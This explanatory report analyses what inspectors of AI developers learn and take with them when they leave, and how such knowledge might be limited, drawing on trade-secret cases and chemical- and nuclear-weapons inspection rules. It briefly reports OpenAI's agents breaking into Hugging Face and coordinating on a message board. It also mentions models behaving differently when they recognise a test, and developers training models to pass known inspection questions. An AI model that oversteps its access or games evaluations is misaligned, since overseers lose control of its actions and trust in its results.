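# Confidential Knowledge Carried Away by Staff Who Leave AI Oversight Bodies

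## What inspectors of AI developers learn and where they go next

AI oversight bodies are government institutes and private organisations that examine the most capable artificial intelligence systems, mainly for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Their inspectors, who may be employees, secondees or contractors, often see a system before its public release, and over time they see systems from competing companies. When inspectors change jobs, they take what they have learned about each company with them. The oversight body has to keep that knowledge from the wrong people without making the work so unattractive that competent people won't do it.

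Suppose an inspector spends three years testing models at three rival developers, A, B and C, and then accepts a research post at B. She copies no files, but she remembers that A gave up on a training method after months of poor results, that C had an unusual way of filtering its training data, and roughly which attacks got past each company's safeguards. A few weeks after she starts, a colleague asks her whether the method A abandoned is worth trying. She can give a useful answer, but it would draw on A's confidential work. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally pass on tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody writes down, in this way.

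### What an inspector can see

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Losing the weights would be about the worst thing that could happen to a developer, but a departing inspector is unlikely to have memorized them and may never have had the file. Developers can keep the weights on their own servers and let inspectors send requests to the model through an interface.

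What an inspector learns depends on how much access she had. With what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, she sends prompts and reads the answers. This can include access to checkpoints from several stages of training, the model's raw reasoning, and a "helpful-only" version that lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. It can also include the ability to turn off the classifiers, the separate filters that screen prompts and answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune it, which means training it further on the inspector's own data. An inspector with this access can sometimes calculate details that nobody told her, because the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can reveal its size and parts of its architecture. White-box access gives a full view of the internal states, and Charnock and colleagues see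 some chance that an evaluator could use it to reconstruct parts of the model, or even its weights.

Inspectors also learn from what developers explain on paper or in meetings. At the fullest level of disclosure that Charnock and colleagues describe, inspectors learn the composition of the training data, how the company filters it and how it generates synthetic data. They read complete internal test reports and transcripts of staff attacking their own model. They may also know the design of the safety filters and the thresholds at which they trigger. This information is far easier to remember than a file of model weights.

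AI developers already share some confidential information with outsiders. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it had given outside testers early checkpoints, selected internal results and models with fewer safeguards, and that several organisations could read the model's reasoning directly. When it released open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, OpenAI also asked outsiders to review how it had estimated the worst that a malicious user could do with them. It shared test outputs and details of its fine-tuning method with these reviewers over several weeks.

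Much of this material would count as a trade secret, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Some of it, such as a set of prompts that defeats a company's biological-weapons filter, would be of little use to a competitor but dangerous in the hands of an attacker, so a safeguard aimed only at rival employers will miss part of the problem.

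Current inspections are often too short for inspectors to learn much. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute and the private evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the nonprofit SecureBio got four business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026, although a voluntary standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An evaluator who has prompted a model for four days knows a fair amount about how it misbehaves but little about how the developer built it. Embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer for weeks or months, will know more. The consulting firm Accenture, for example, is to have employee-like access at Anthropic under an arrangement announced in September 2026. Access that broad could include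 source code and security arrangements, which would give assessors more confidential knowledge to take with them when they leave.

### Who inspects, and on what footing

The UK's AI Security Institute, which began as the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported in October 2026. It tested GPT-6 Astra before the public launch, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, and by October it was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But events that autumn showed that voluntary agreements guarantee little. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quoted a letter in which the institute said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model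 at release. The Tribune also cited a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them.

A developer that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, and may do so if it believes a former inspector took its methods to a competitor. An oversight body without legal powers therefore needs to handle staff departures well to keep operating.

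The comparable body in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. The earlier institute had reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). It is now less clear which parts of the US government do what. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators ask the administration to name the agencies and officials responsible for evaluating model risk, in a list that includes the Center, the National Security Agency and the National Security Council. A 2026 executive order provides for an arrangement between developers and the US government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this arrangement "voluntary", in quotation marks.

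The EU has gone furthest towards putting evaluators' access in writing. The EU AI Office oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, and a Code of Practice asks developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code leaves "appropriate" largely undefined, though it sets 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of talks before it could begin testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

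Private evaluators such as METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research negotiate the terms of their work with each developer. NPR reported that no law yet requires developers to admit them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

No international inspectorate for AI exists, though Darren Jones, a former British minister, called in September 2026 for a multinational treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. Anyone designing an inspectorate has to borrow from other fields, for instance the secrecy rules of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

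### Where they go

The people who can do this work mostly come from the companies they inspect. The AI Security Institute has advertised its "senior alumni" of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a strength. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that evaluators need real expertise, so their careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess. A rule that disqualified anyone with a link to a developer would leave very few inspectors. For many inspectors, taking a job at a developer means returning to the industry they came from.

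Companies worry most about inspectors who leave for a rival developer, because the rival can put their knowledge straight to commercial use. These inspectors also know the oversight body's own tests, including what the tests fail to catch. The new employer could harm the oversight body by using that knowledge to prepare a model for inspection.

Moves into government raise a different concern. Oliver Ilott, the founding director of the UK institute, became interim director general for AI in the department that houses it, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Both moves were within the UK government. If either had gone to work for another country's government, developers might reasonably have worried that information they disclosed for a safety test would influence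 trade policy or reach an intelligence service. An international inspectorate would face this concern constantly, because it would recruit staff from many countries who would later return home.

Other leavers start new organizations or go into public life. Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the UK institute (*Why I joined AISI*). In *Reflections on AISI*, he announced that he was leaving, for family reasons, to start a nonprofit for alignment research in the San Francisco Bay Area. A founder has no established employer whose legal department could keep them off certain projects. They may also want to publish, which makes it important to distinguish general expertise from a developer's secrets.

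### Three moves from public posts to Anthropic

Elizabeth Kelly's move is the closest case to that of the inspector who leaves for company B. She was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute and oversaw its testing agreements with two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic. She left in February 2025 after about a year and is now Head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*, a short biography. A director may know the conclusions about every company but few technical details. Her official biography, NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly*, describes her job as leadership, management and oversight, without specifying whether she ever handled an unreleased model or read detailed results about one of OpenAI's.

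Matt Clifford's case drew far more attention, though the public record ties him less closely to model testing. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reported on 2 September 2026 that he would lead Anthropic's work with governments outside North America while remaining chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. Clifford had helped create the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. He had also advised the prime minister on AI, a post that Kennedy Trust's *Harnessing the power of AI* describes as aimed at growing the UK's AI sector and spreading the technology's use. These jobs involved policy, funding and institution-building, and their descriptions include no inspection of developers' models.

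The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026) noted that ARIA held a commercial licence with Anthropic and with other AI providers. ARIA also learns things from the researchers and companies it funds. Anthropic said that Clifford did not see its commercial discussions with ARIA, which ARIA's executives handled behind an ethical wall, a barrier that keeps certain staff away from certain information. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy also worried that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy into a company can make it harder for the government to argue for caution later.

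Rishi Sunak, prime minister until July 2024, became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) records that he first had to seek advice from the committee, which reviews former ministers' jobs. His case, too, concerns knowledge of government policy. Of the three people who moved, only Kelly ran an inspecting body, while Clifford and Sunak had influence over AI policy. A rule written for people like them might do little about a tester who remembers confidential details.

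### Four remedies that people confuse

The Clifford affair is more useful as a test of remedies. Whenever somebody makes such a move, people propose four different remedies and often treat them as interchangeable.

A duty of non-disclosure bars people who leave from passing confidential information to anyone unauthorised, while a duty of non-use also bars them from exploiting it themselves, even if they tell nobody. If the inspector at company B explains that A tried the method and failed, she has disclosed A's secret. If she says only "I wouldn't bother" and steers her team towards something else, she has arguably used the secret without disclosing it. An agreement with only a non-disclosure clause does not cover that kind of use. OpenAI's published contract excerpts for outside testers include both duties, requiring the tester to keep the information confidential and to use it only for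 the work for OpenAI.

A cooling-off period bars departing staff from certain jobs for a time, or requires them to get permission first. The hope is that what they know will be out of date by the time they start the new job, but the period itself doesn't restrict how they use or share it. Recusal means stepping back from particular decisions because of a conflict of interest. It protects those decisions but doesn't change what the person already knows.

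The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), told Parliament in a letter that officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July 2026 and agreed protections in August. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and there would be safeguards against using ARIA's information to the company's advantage. There was no cooling-off period, since he was to hold both posts at once. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, responded in a letter of 4 September, published as the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what prevented the sharing of commercially valuable information, "intentional or otherwise", and whether the government accepted that some conflicts are too serious for recusal. Two days later Clifford decided to resign as ARIA's chair, with a handover lasting until 6 November.

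The terms for that handover are stricter. They bar new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic and require ARIA to report to the department every two weeks on how it is applying the measures. Even so, the duty not to use what Clifford learned as chair rests mainly on Clifford himself, who "should ensure" that it does not benefit Anthropic. Officials can check the minutes to see whether he left the room, but they have no comparable way to check what knowledge he uses when he gives advice at Anthropic. The same would be true of an inspector.

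### Known leaks

The published accounts of these three moves document no leak. The Next Web reported that nobody had accused Clifford of anything improper, and ARIA and Anthropic said the ethical wall had held. Charnock and colleagues, writing about outside evaluators in general, describe leaks of proprietary information as possible but unlikely.

The absence of known leaks is weak evidence that former inspectors keep secrets. A remembered fact leaves no download log, and company A will probably never learn why company B dropped a line of research. Even if it did, it might settle the matter privately, since a public complaint would reveal which secret was valuable. Government testing of AI models is only a few years old, so few inspectors have left yet, and most of those saw less than an embedded assessor will.

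## Judging what a departure puts at risk, and for how long

When an inspector who has tested models at companies A, B and C resigns to join B, the oversight body needs to list what she knows that could do damage. Her inspection records will help more than her job title, because they show which models she examined, for how long and with what access. If she had only black-box access to A's model but white-box access to C's, most of the list will probably concern C. The body can check server logs to see which documents she opened, but it has to ask her about conversations, which the logs don't record.

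For each item, the list should record whether she can remember it or would have had to copy it, who would gain from it, and how quickly it will lose its value. The list can leave out B's own methods, which B already knows, but it has to include what the oversight body thinks of B.

### Five classes of knowledge

A leaver could take model weights only by copying the file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes and would take about 44 hours to upload at 100 megabits a second. That size is realistic, since Tunguz, a technology investor, lists two open-weight models from July 2026 with 2.4 and 2.8 trillion parameters. A 44-hour upload gives security staff a chance to notice it, but a line a hundred times faster would carry the same file in 27 minutes, and a portable drive can hold it.

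A rival could study a stolen model, and a hostile state or criminal group could run it without the developer's filters. The thief's advantage shrinks as open-weight models reach the same level. If an inspector only sent requests to the model, this entry needs little more than a check of the logs to confirm that.

A useful training insight, by contrast, may fit in a sentence. "Method X helps small models and stops helping large ones" is under 60 bytes, and it could save a rival months of experiments. Lessons from failed experiments are especially easy to carry away, because the listener only needs to know what to avoid. For a method that works, the leaver may remember the idea but not the code or the exact settings, which the new employer would have to work out again. Rival developers gain most from this class, followed by governments that want to build their own models. Its value falls when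 the developer publishes the method, when others discover it independently, or when something better replaces it.

Test results fall somewhere in between. An inspector will remember that C's unreleased model did surprisingly well at finding software flaws, or that it behaved differently when it seemed to recognise a test, but she won't remember thousands of transcripts. A rival can learn from the headline result how far ahead C is and perhaps when C will be ready to release the model. Much of that value disappears once C releases the model and anyone can test it. Results that C never publishes keep their value longer, especially embarrassing ones.

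Known weaknesses in safeguards and security are often simple enough to remember. An inspector may recall a trick that gets a model to answer a forbidden question, the kind of request that a filter misses, or the part of a network that nobody monitors. Attackers would gain most from this class of information, as Charnock and colleagues warn, though a competitor could use it to check its own models for the same fault. How long the information stays valuable depends on when the developer fixes the weakness.

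The last class, inspection plans, is the oversight body's own secret. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass them, and one that knows which area inspectors mean to visit can tidy up only that area. Departing staff can easily remember dates and topics, but they would have to copy a large set of test questions. In auditing, a big firm obtained the US regulator's confidential inspection plans through people it had hired from the regulator. A plan for one visit is worthless after the visit, but a test reused every year can stay valuable until the body stops using it.

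### Putting numbers on the loss of value

To decide how long a leaver's knowledge matters, an oversight body has to replace "it will soon be out of date" with a number of months. One simple way is to give each item of knowledge a half-life, the time in which it loses half its value. If the half-life is *h* months, the share of value left after *t* months is 0.5 raised to the power *t/h*. Both half-lives in this example are assumed for illustration, not measured.

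| Half-life | Value left after 6 months | Value left after 12 months | Time until 10% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 35% | 12.5% | 13 months |
| 12 months | 71% | 50% | 40 months |

A year away from the industry removes most of the value if the shorter half-life is right, but only half of it if the longer one is. Anyone who says a waiting period is long enough is assuming a half-life, whether or not they state it.

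The time followers take to match the leaders is a rough check on these assumptions. The research group Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability; its earlier estimate was three months. The newsletter Interconnects puts the gap on the same index at roughly three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, but cautions that the simple test set-ups behind such figures give an incomplete picture. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight.

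The gap also varies by field. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open models 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months for cyber as of October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it well behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks.

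These figures make a half-life of 4 months plausible for knowledge of how capable a particular model is. They are weaker evidence about training methods, because a follower may reach the same score with a different method and could still save a great deal of money by learning the leader's. The estimates also compare closed models with open ones, whereas a departing inspector may well join another closed developer that is only weeks behind. For an unpublished method, 12 months seems the safer assumption, though the evidence for it is thin.

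### What developers pay to keep leavers away

The length of a paid non-compete suggests how long a developer thinks its secrets will last. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, wrote that Google DeepMind was reportedly holding some AI researchers to non-compete clauses of 6 to 12 months, during which they received their normal salaries but had no work. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025), the clauses applied especially to people on key projects such as the Gemini models, and some senior researchers had to wait a full year. Google said that it used non-competes "selectively to protect our legitimate interests".

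DeepMind's willingness to pay for a second six months of waiting doesn't establish that its secrets stay valuable for about a year, because the extra time gives it nearly the same protection whether their half-life is 4 months or 12. With a 4-month half-life, their value falls from 35% to 12.5% of the original over those six months, a drop of about 23 percentage points. With a 12-month half-life, it falls from 71% to 50%, a drop of about 21.

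The length of the clauses reflects other things too. A non-compete keeps a talented researcher out of a rival's laboratory even if she knows no secrets, and it discourages colleagues from leaving. TechRepublic notes that British courts accept non-competes only if they are "reasonable", while in California they are unenforceable, so DeepMind might want two years and settle for one. Still, the practice shows that a well-informed company thinks it worth paying at least some of its staff for six months to keep them from joining competitors. That company would struggle to argue that an inspector with similar knowledge could safely join a competitor a week after leaving. The statutory waiting periods that bind public officials rest on different reasoning.

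### Why weaknesses follow a different clock

Knowledge of a security weakness keeps its full value until somebody fixes the weakness, and then it may have none. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), filed against OpenAI and two former employees, contains an example. Apple alleges that one of them, the engineer Chang Liu, discovered after joining OpenAI that a previously unknown login bug still let him into Apple's shared folders, and that he downloaded dozens of confidential files over several weeks. Apple says it fixed the bug quickly once it found out. A six-month waiting period before the new job would not have fixed it.

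Weaknesses in an AI model can be harder to fix than a login bug. A developer can block the exact prompts that an inspector reported while the general trick behind them still works with different wording. If the trick also works on the developer's next model, which can do more harm, it becomes more valuable. For open-weight models there may be no fix, because the developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. A flaw in a company's network layout could also take years to remove. The list should therefore note whether the developer knows about each weakness and has confirmed a repair. Without that confirmation, the oversight body should assume that the weakness is still as valuable as when the inspector found it.

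### Commercial harm

If company B profits from company A's secrets, the loss falls mainly on A, and a court can try to repair it by awarding damages or ordering B to stop. AI companies now often ask courts to do this. *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (Schliep, 2026) cites lawyers who say that companies are turning to such suits because engineers are in fierce demand and AI technology has little other legal protection. The suits it describes concern companies' own employees, who knew one company well.

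xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. According to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025), xAI alleged that Li copied confidential documents to a personal system three days before he resigned to join OpenAI, and that he deleted logs to hide it. He then signed a statement, which xAI says was false, that he had returned company property and deleted any copies. Li did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

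xAI had less success when it sued OpenAI itself. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 because, as North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026) reported, xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced the theft or that the former employees used stolen secrets in their new jobs. She dismissed it again in June and did not let xAI amend it. Her reasoning, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), was that asking new hires to talk about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal.

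That ruling is relevant to the colleague at B who asks the inspector whether A's abandoned method is worth trying. Under Lin's reasoning, A might have no claim against B just because the colleague asked, although the inspector could still breach her own duties by answering. The ruling is one trial judge's view of one company's allegations, and Lin did not have to decide what the former employees had told OpenAI.

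Apple's suit, filed in July 2026, concerns remembered knowledge more directly. Besides the copied files, Apple alleges that former staff used what they knew of its secrets to help OpenAI develop hardware. It says that Tang Tan, once an Apple vice-president and now OpenAI's hardware chief, used an internal codename in job interviews to ask about an unannounced product, and told candidates to bring actual parts for "show and tell". If this is true, information was leaking before the candidates changed jobs, and the same risk would arise if an inspector interviewed at B while still working for the oversight body.

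OpenAI denies the allegations and has argued that Apple was treating "ordinary job interviews" as theft of secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*). Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of people from Apple is legal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if those hires took confidential documents and OpenAI was using them.

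At a hearing on 14 October 2026, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple on an injunction. OpenAI agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, and to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices. Such images can reveal copied files but not what an engineer remembers. OpenAI countersued in November. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* describes OpenAI's claim that Apple learned about a new device and OpenAI's future hardware plans by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI. In an earlier filing, OpenAI had said this person sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts. Apple has said it has policies to prevent the use of former employers' confidential information.

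These cases give only limited guidance on how long an AI developer's secrets last. Lowenstein Sandler's *Apple's Trade Secret Claims Could Disrupt OpenAI's Hardware Plans* points out that the Apple dispute does not centre on AI models. Some of the secrets at issue concern unreleased products and will lose much of their value at launch, while a manufacturing technique could stay valuable through several product generations.

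They also can't show how often people misuse remembered knowledge. Companies tend to sue when they find a trail of files, because they can put that evidence before a judge. Apple complains that it can't see what happens inside OpenAI.

Most inspectors also know less about any one developer than these employees did. Liu had spent eight years at Apple, and Li was one of about 20 early engineers on xAI's main model. B could learn more about A by hiring one of A's own researchers, and developers often hire from each other. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* lists recent moves, including Noam Shazeer's from Google to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper's from Google to Anthropic. Much of what an inspector knows about A's training methods may therefore reach B anyway. B can't easily get a comparison of several rivals, or the oversight body's plans, from A's former staff. A list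 based only on trade-secret suits would give these two kinds of knowledge too little attention.

### Harm to security

When a hostile state obtains weights or methods, the damage extends well beyond the developer, and no payment to the developer would undo it. The best-documented prosecution of an AI company's employee in this area is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's custom chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training AI models. Ding did not take model weights.

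While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a line about Google's computing platform from a document that his company circulated in November 2023: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The material was then between 7 and 18 months old. Ding was trying to impress investors, so this is weak evidence of what the files were worth, but he evidently expected people to believe they were still useful. Knowledge of how to build a large computing system probably stays useful for longer than knowledge of how one model performs.

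A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explained that those charges required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria found too little evidence of that for the period when Ding was uploading the files. He had earlier ruled, according to Courthouse News, that the law does not require the foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported that the standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought did not fully reflect how serious the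 theft was.

The case shows that an insider can take valuable AI secrets without copying the weights, and that the commercial and security categories overlap. The same pages could help a start-up or a government, and even after a trial the judge found too little proof that Ding had meant them for a government. An oversight body drawing up its list can't expect to know where information will end up either, so it should mark an item as a security risk if a hostile state could use it, whatever the leaver's plans.

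Ding's case is a poor guide to how an inspector would cause such harm. He had standing access to Google's network and spent about a year copying files. An inspector who visits for a few weeks has fewer chances to do that, and a large transfer should stand out more. But she might know of a weakness in the security of several developers, and that knowledge could help a state's hackers steal the weights.

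### The list for one inspector

Suppose the inspector starts at B six months after her last inspection. Using the illustrative half-lives, with 12 months for training methods and 4 months for test results, the oversight body might draw up this list:

| Item | Remembered or copied | Who would gain | Value left when she starts at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model weights | Copied only; logs show she never had the file | Nobody | Not at risk |
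| The training method A abandoned | Remembered | B | 71% |
| C's way of filtering training data | Idea remembered, code copied | B, or a state building its own model | 71%, less if C publishes it |
| C's test scores before release | Headlines remembered, transcripts copied | B | 35%, close to zero if C has released the model |
| A way past A's biological-weapons filter | Remembered | Attackers | 100% until A fixes it |
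| Tests planned for B's next model | Topics remembered, full question set copied | B | 100% until the body runs or replaces them |

Each percentage is a share of that item's own starting value, so the percentages can't be compared directly across rows. The filter weakness could matter more than everything else on the list even if only a fraction of it still worked. A longer wait before the new job would lower the figures for the training methods and the test scores, but not for the filter weakness, which A has to repair, or the planned tests, which the oversight body can rewrite before she starts.

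## Limiting what each inspector sees and can copy

The inspector could have taken less to B if she had seen less. Chemical-weapons inspectors have worked under limits on what they see since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. They have to establish that a plant makes no nerve agent, while its owner wants to keep them from learning how it makes its pesticides. While diplomats were still negotiating the treaty, *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) noted a widely shared view that the treaty could put more confidential information at risk than any earlier arms control agreement.

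### Asking only for what the mandate needs

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to request only the information they need to fulfil their mandate. They may not record anything they come across that is unrelated to compliance. Each post has a formal description of how much confidential information its holder needs. Photographs and plans that matter for only one site can stay locked up there. As far as possible, the OPCW must store what it takes away in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant.

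These rules mostly deal with records. An inspector who walks past an unusual reactor will remember it even if she isn't allowed to sketch it. The treaty addresses this through managed access, a set of rules that let the inspected party hide what the inspector doesn't need to see.

### A managed-access inspection, step by step

Managed access matters most in a challenge inspection, which one member state can demand when it suspects another of breaking the treaty at a particular site. Suppose the site is an army depot of 20 buildings that also houses secret radio equipment. Under the treaty's rules, which appear in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the inspection would go roughly like this:

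1. The OPCW picks a team no larger than the job requires, with no nationals of the accusing or the accused state. It tells the accused state which site it means at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country.
2. The accused state brings the team to the depot within 36 hours of its arrival. If they disagree about the boundary of the area to inspect, they can negotiate for another 72 hours, so access has to begin within 108. In the meantime the state, and later the team, log the vehicles that leave.
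3. The depot's staff brief the team and point out the radio equipment as sensitive and unrelated to the accusation. The team writes an inspection plan that starts with the least intrusive methods it finds acceptable.
4. The staff clear papers from the offices, log off the computers and cover the radios. They may ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of the 20 buildings instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases they may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.
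5. When the inspectors take samples, the state may restrict the analysis to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists are present or absent. The inspectors then don't learn what else was in the tank.
6. If a covered object could be a chemical weapon, the state has to make every reasonable effort to show that it isn't. It might lift part of the cover, or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway.
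7. The inspection ends after 84 hours unless the state agrees to extend it. The team may not keep material that proved irrelevant, and the state can ask the OPCW not to circulate unrelated confidential details from the draft report.

The state decides how far to lift a cover, so it could use one to hide a violation. The treaty forbids this, and the team has to assess in its report how much access it received. An AI inspectorate that let developers shield material would need the same reporting rule, because otherwise a developer could refuse a request without consequence.

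The evidence that managed access works comes mostly from rehearsals. Greco describes four trial inspections at British military sites, after which the British government, judging its own trials, concluded that inspectors could check even a nuclear weapons store without learning its secrets. No state requested a real challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, though the OPCW has to stay ready for one, as its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reaffirms.

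### A device that answers yes or no

Inspectors of nuclear warheads face a harder version of the problem, because the object they need to check contains the secret. Radiation from a warhead can identify its plutonium, but a full measurement could also reveal how the warhead is built. Covering the warhead doesn't help if the inspector has to confirm that it is real.

Weapons laboratories have therefore developed the information barrier. A detector measures the object, and a computer sealed in the same device compares the reading with a threshold that both sides agreed beforehand, such as a minimum share of weapons-grade plutonium. The device lights a green or red lamp to show the result and stores nothing else. An inspector who later changes jobs can tell her new employer only the result of the measurement, not the reading itself. British and Norwegian specialists built a prototype together.

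Both sides have to trust the device. The warhead's owner fears that it leaks the measurement, and the inspector fears that someone has rigged the lamp. One remedy is to build several identical copies from simple parts and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

AI evaluators have already received this kind of one-word answer, but without the device. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR learned almost nothing it could carry to a competitor, but it had to trust OpenAI's assurance.

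Yes-or-no answers can also reveal a lot when combined. Each one can halve the remaining possibilities, so 20 well-chosen questions can single out one possibility in about a million (2^20). An inspector who could keep asking whether a model had more than a given number of parameters would soon know its size almost exactly. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance on the number of questions as well as their wording. Fixed questions work for checking a known danger, such as whether a model's score on a weapons test exceeds a limit, but they won't reveal a danger that nobody thought to ask about.

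### The same limits inside an AI company

An AI inspection can have a narrow mandate too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* notes that the scope the reviewers had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. This kept them away from OpenAI's training methods, but it also stopped them from investigating one of the most important questions about the incident.

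Within the mandate, the developer can let inspectors read documents without taking them away. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, including on-site reading rooms, escorts, accounts that expire automatically and a ban on wireless connections for outside devices. OpenAI's pilot for outside evaluators also has an on-site environment. For large sets of a model's reasoning transcripts, the evaluator Apollo Research proposes machines that the developer controls and that release data only slowly. At 1 megabit a second, the 2-terabyte weights file in the earlier example would take about six months to transfer. A 60-byte training insight would still take less than a thousandth of a second, and an inspector could also memorize it.

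Logging what inspectors open and type helps protect the developer's secrets by discouraging copying, and it gives the oversight body a record it will need when someone resigns. But if the developer keeps the log, it can read every test question the inspectors typed, and the oversight body needs to keep those questions secret.

Having inspectors read a random sample limits how much confidential material they see without letting the developer choose it. Suppose a developer has 10,000 transcripts of its model at work and inspectors read 300 of them. If 100 show a dangerous fault, the chance of finding at least one is about 95%. If only one does, the chance is 3%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find common faults but will usually miss rare ones.

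Separation of duties can mean splitting inspections by topic or by developer, and the choice determines what each inspector learns. Suppose an oversight body covers three developers and four topics: training data, training methods, test results and safeguards. Inspectors assigned one topic at all three developers can compare rivals on that topic, though none of them learns a whole training process. Assigning each inspector all four topics at one developer prevents such comparisons but gives each about as much knowledge of that company as a senior employee has. Limiting each inspector to one topic at one developer avoids both problems, but it takes 12 people instead of 3 or 4, and there may not be enough experts. Someone would also still have to read all 12 sets of findings to judge whether a model is safe, and that person would be the hardest to replace and the most valuable to a rival.

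### Tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets

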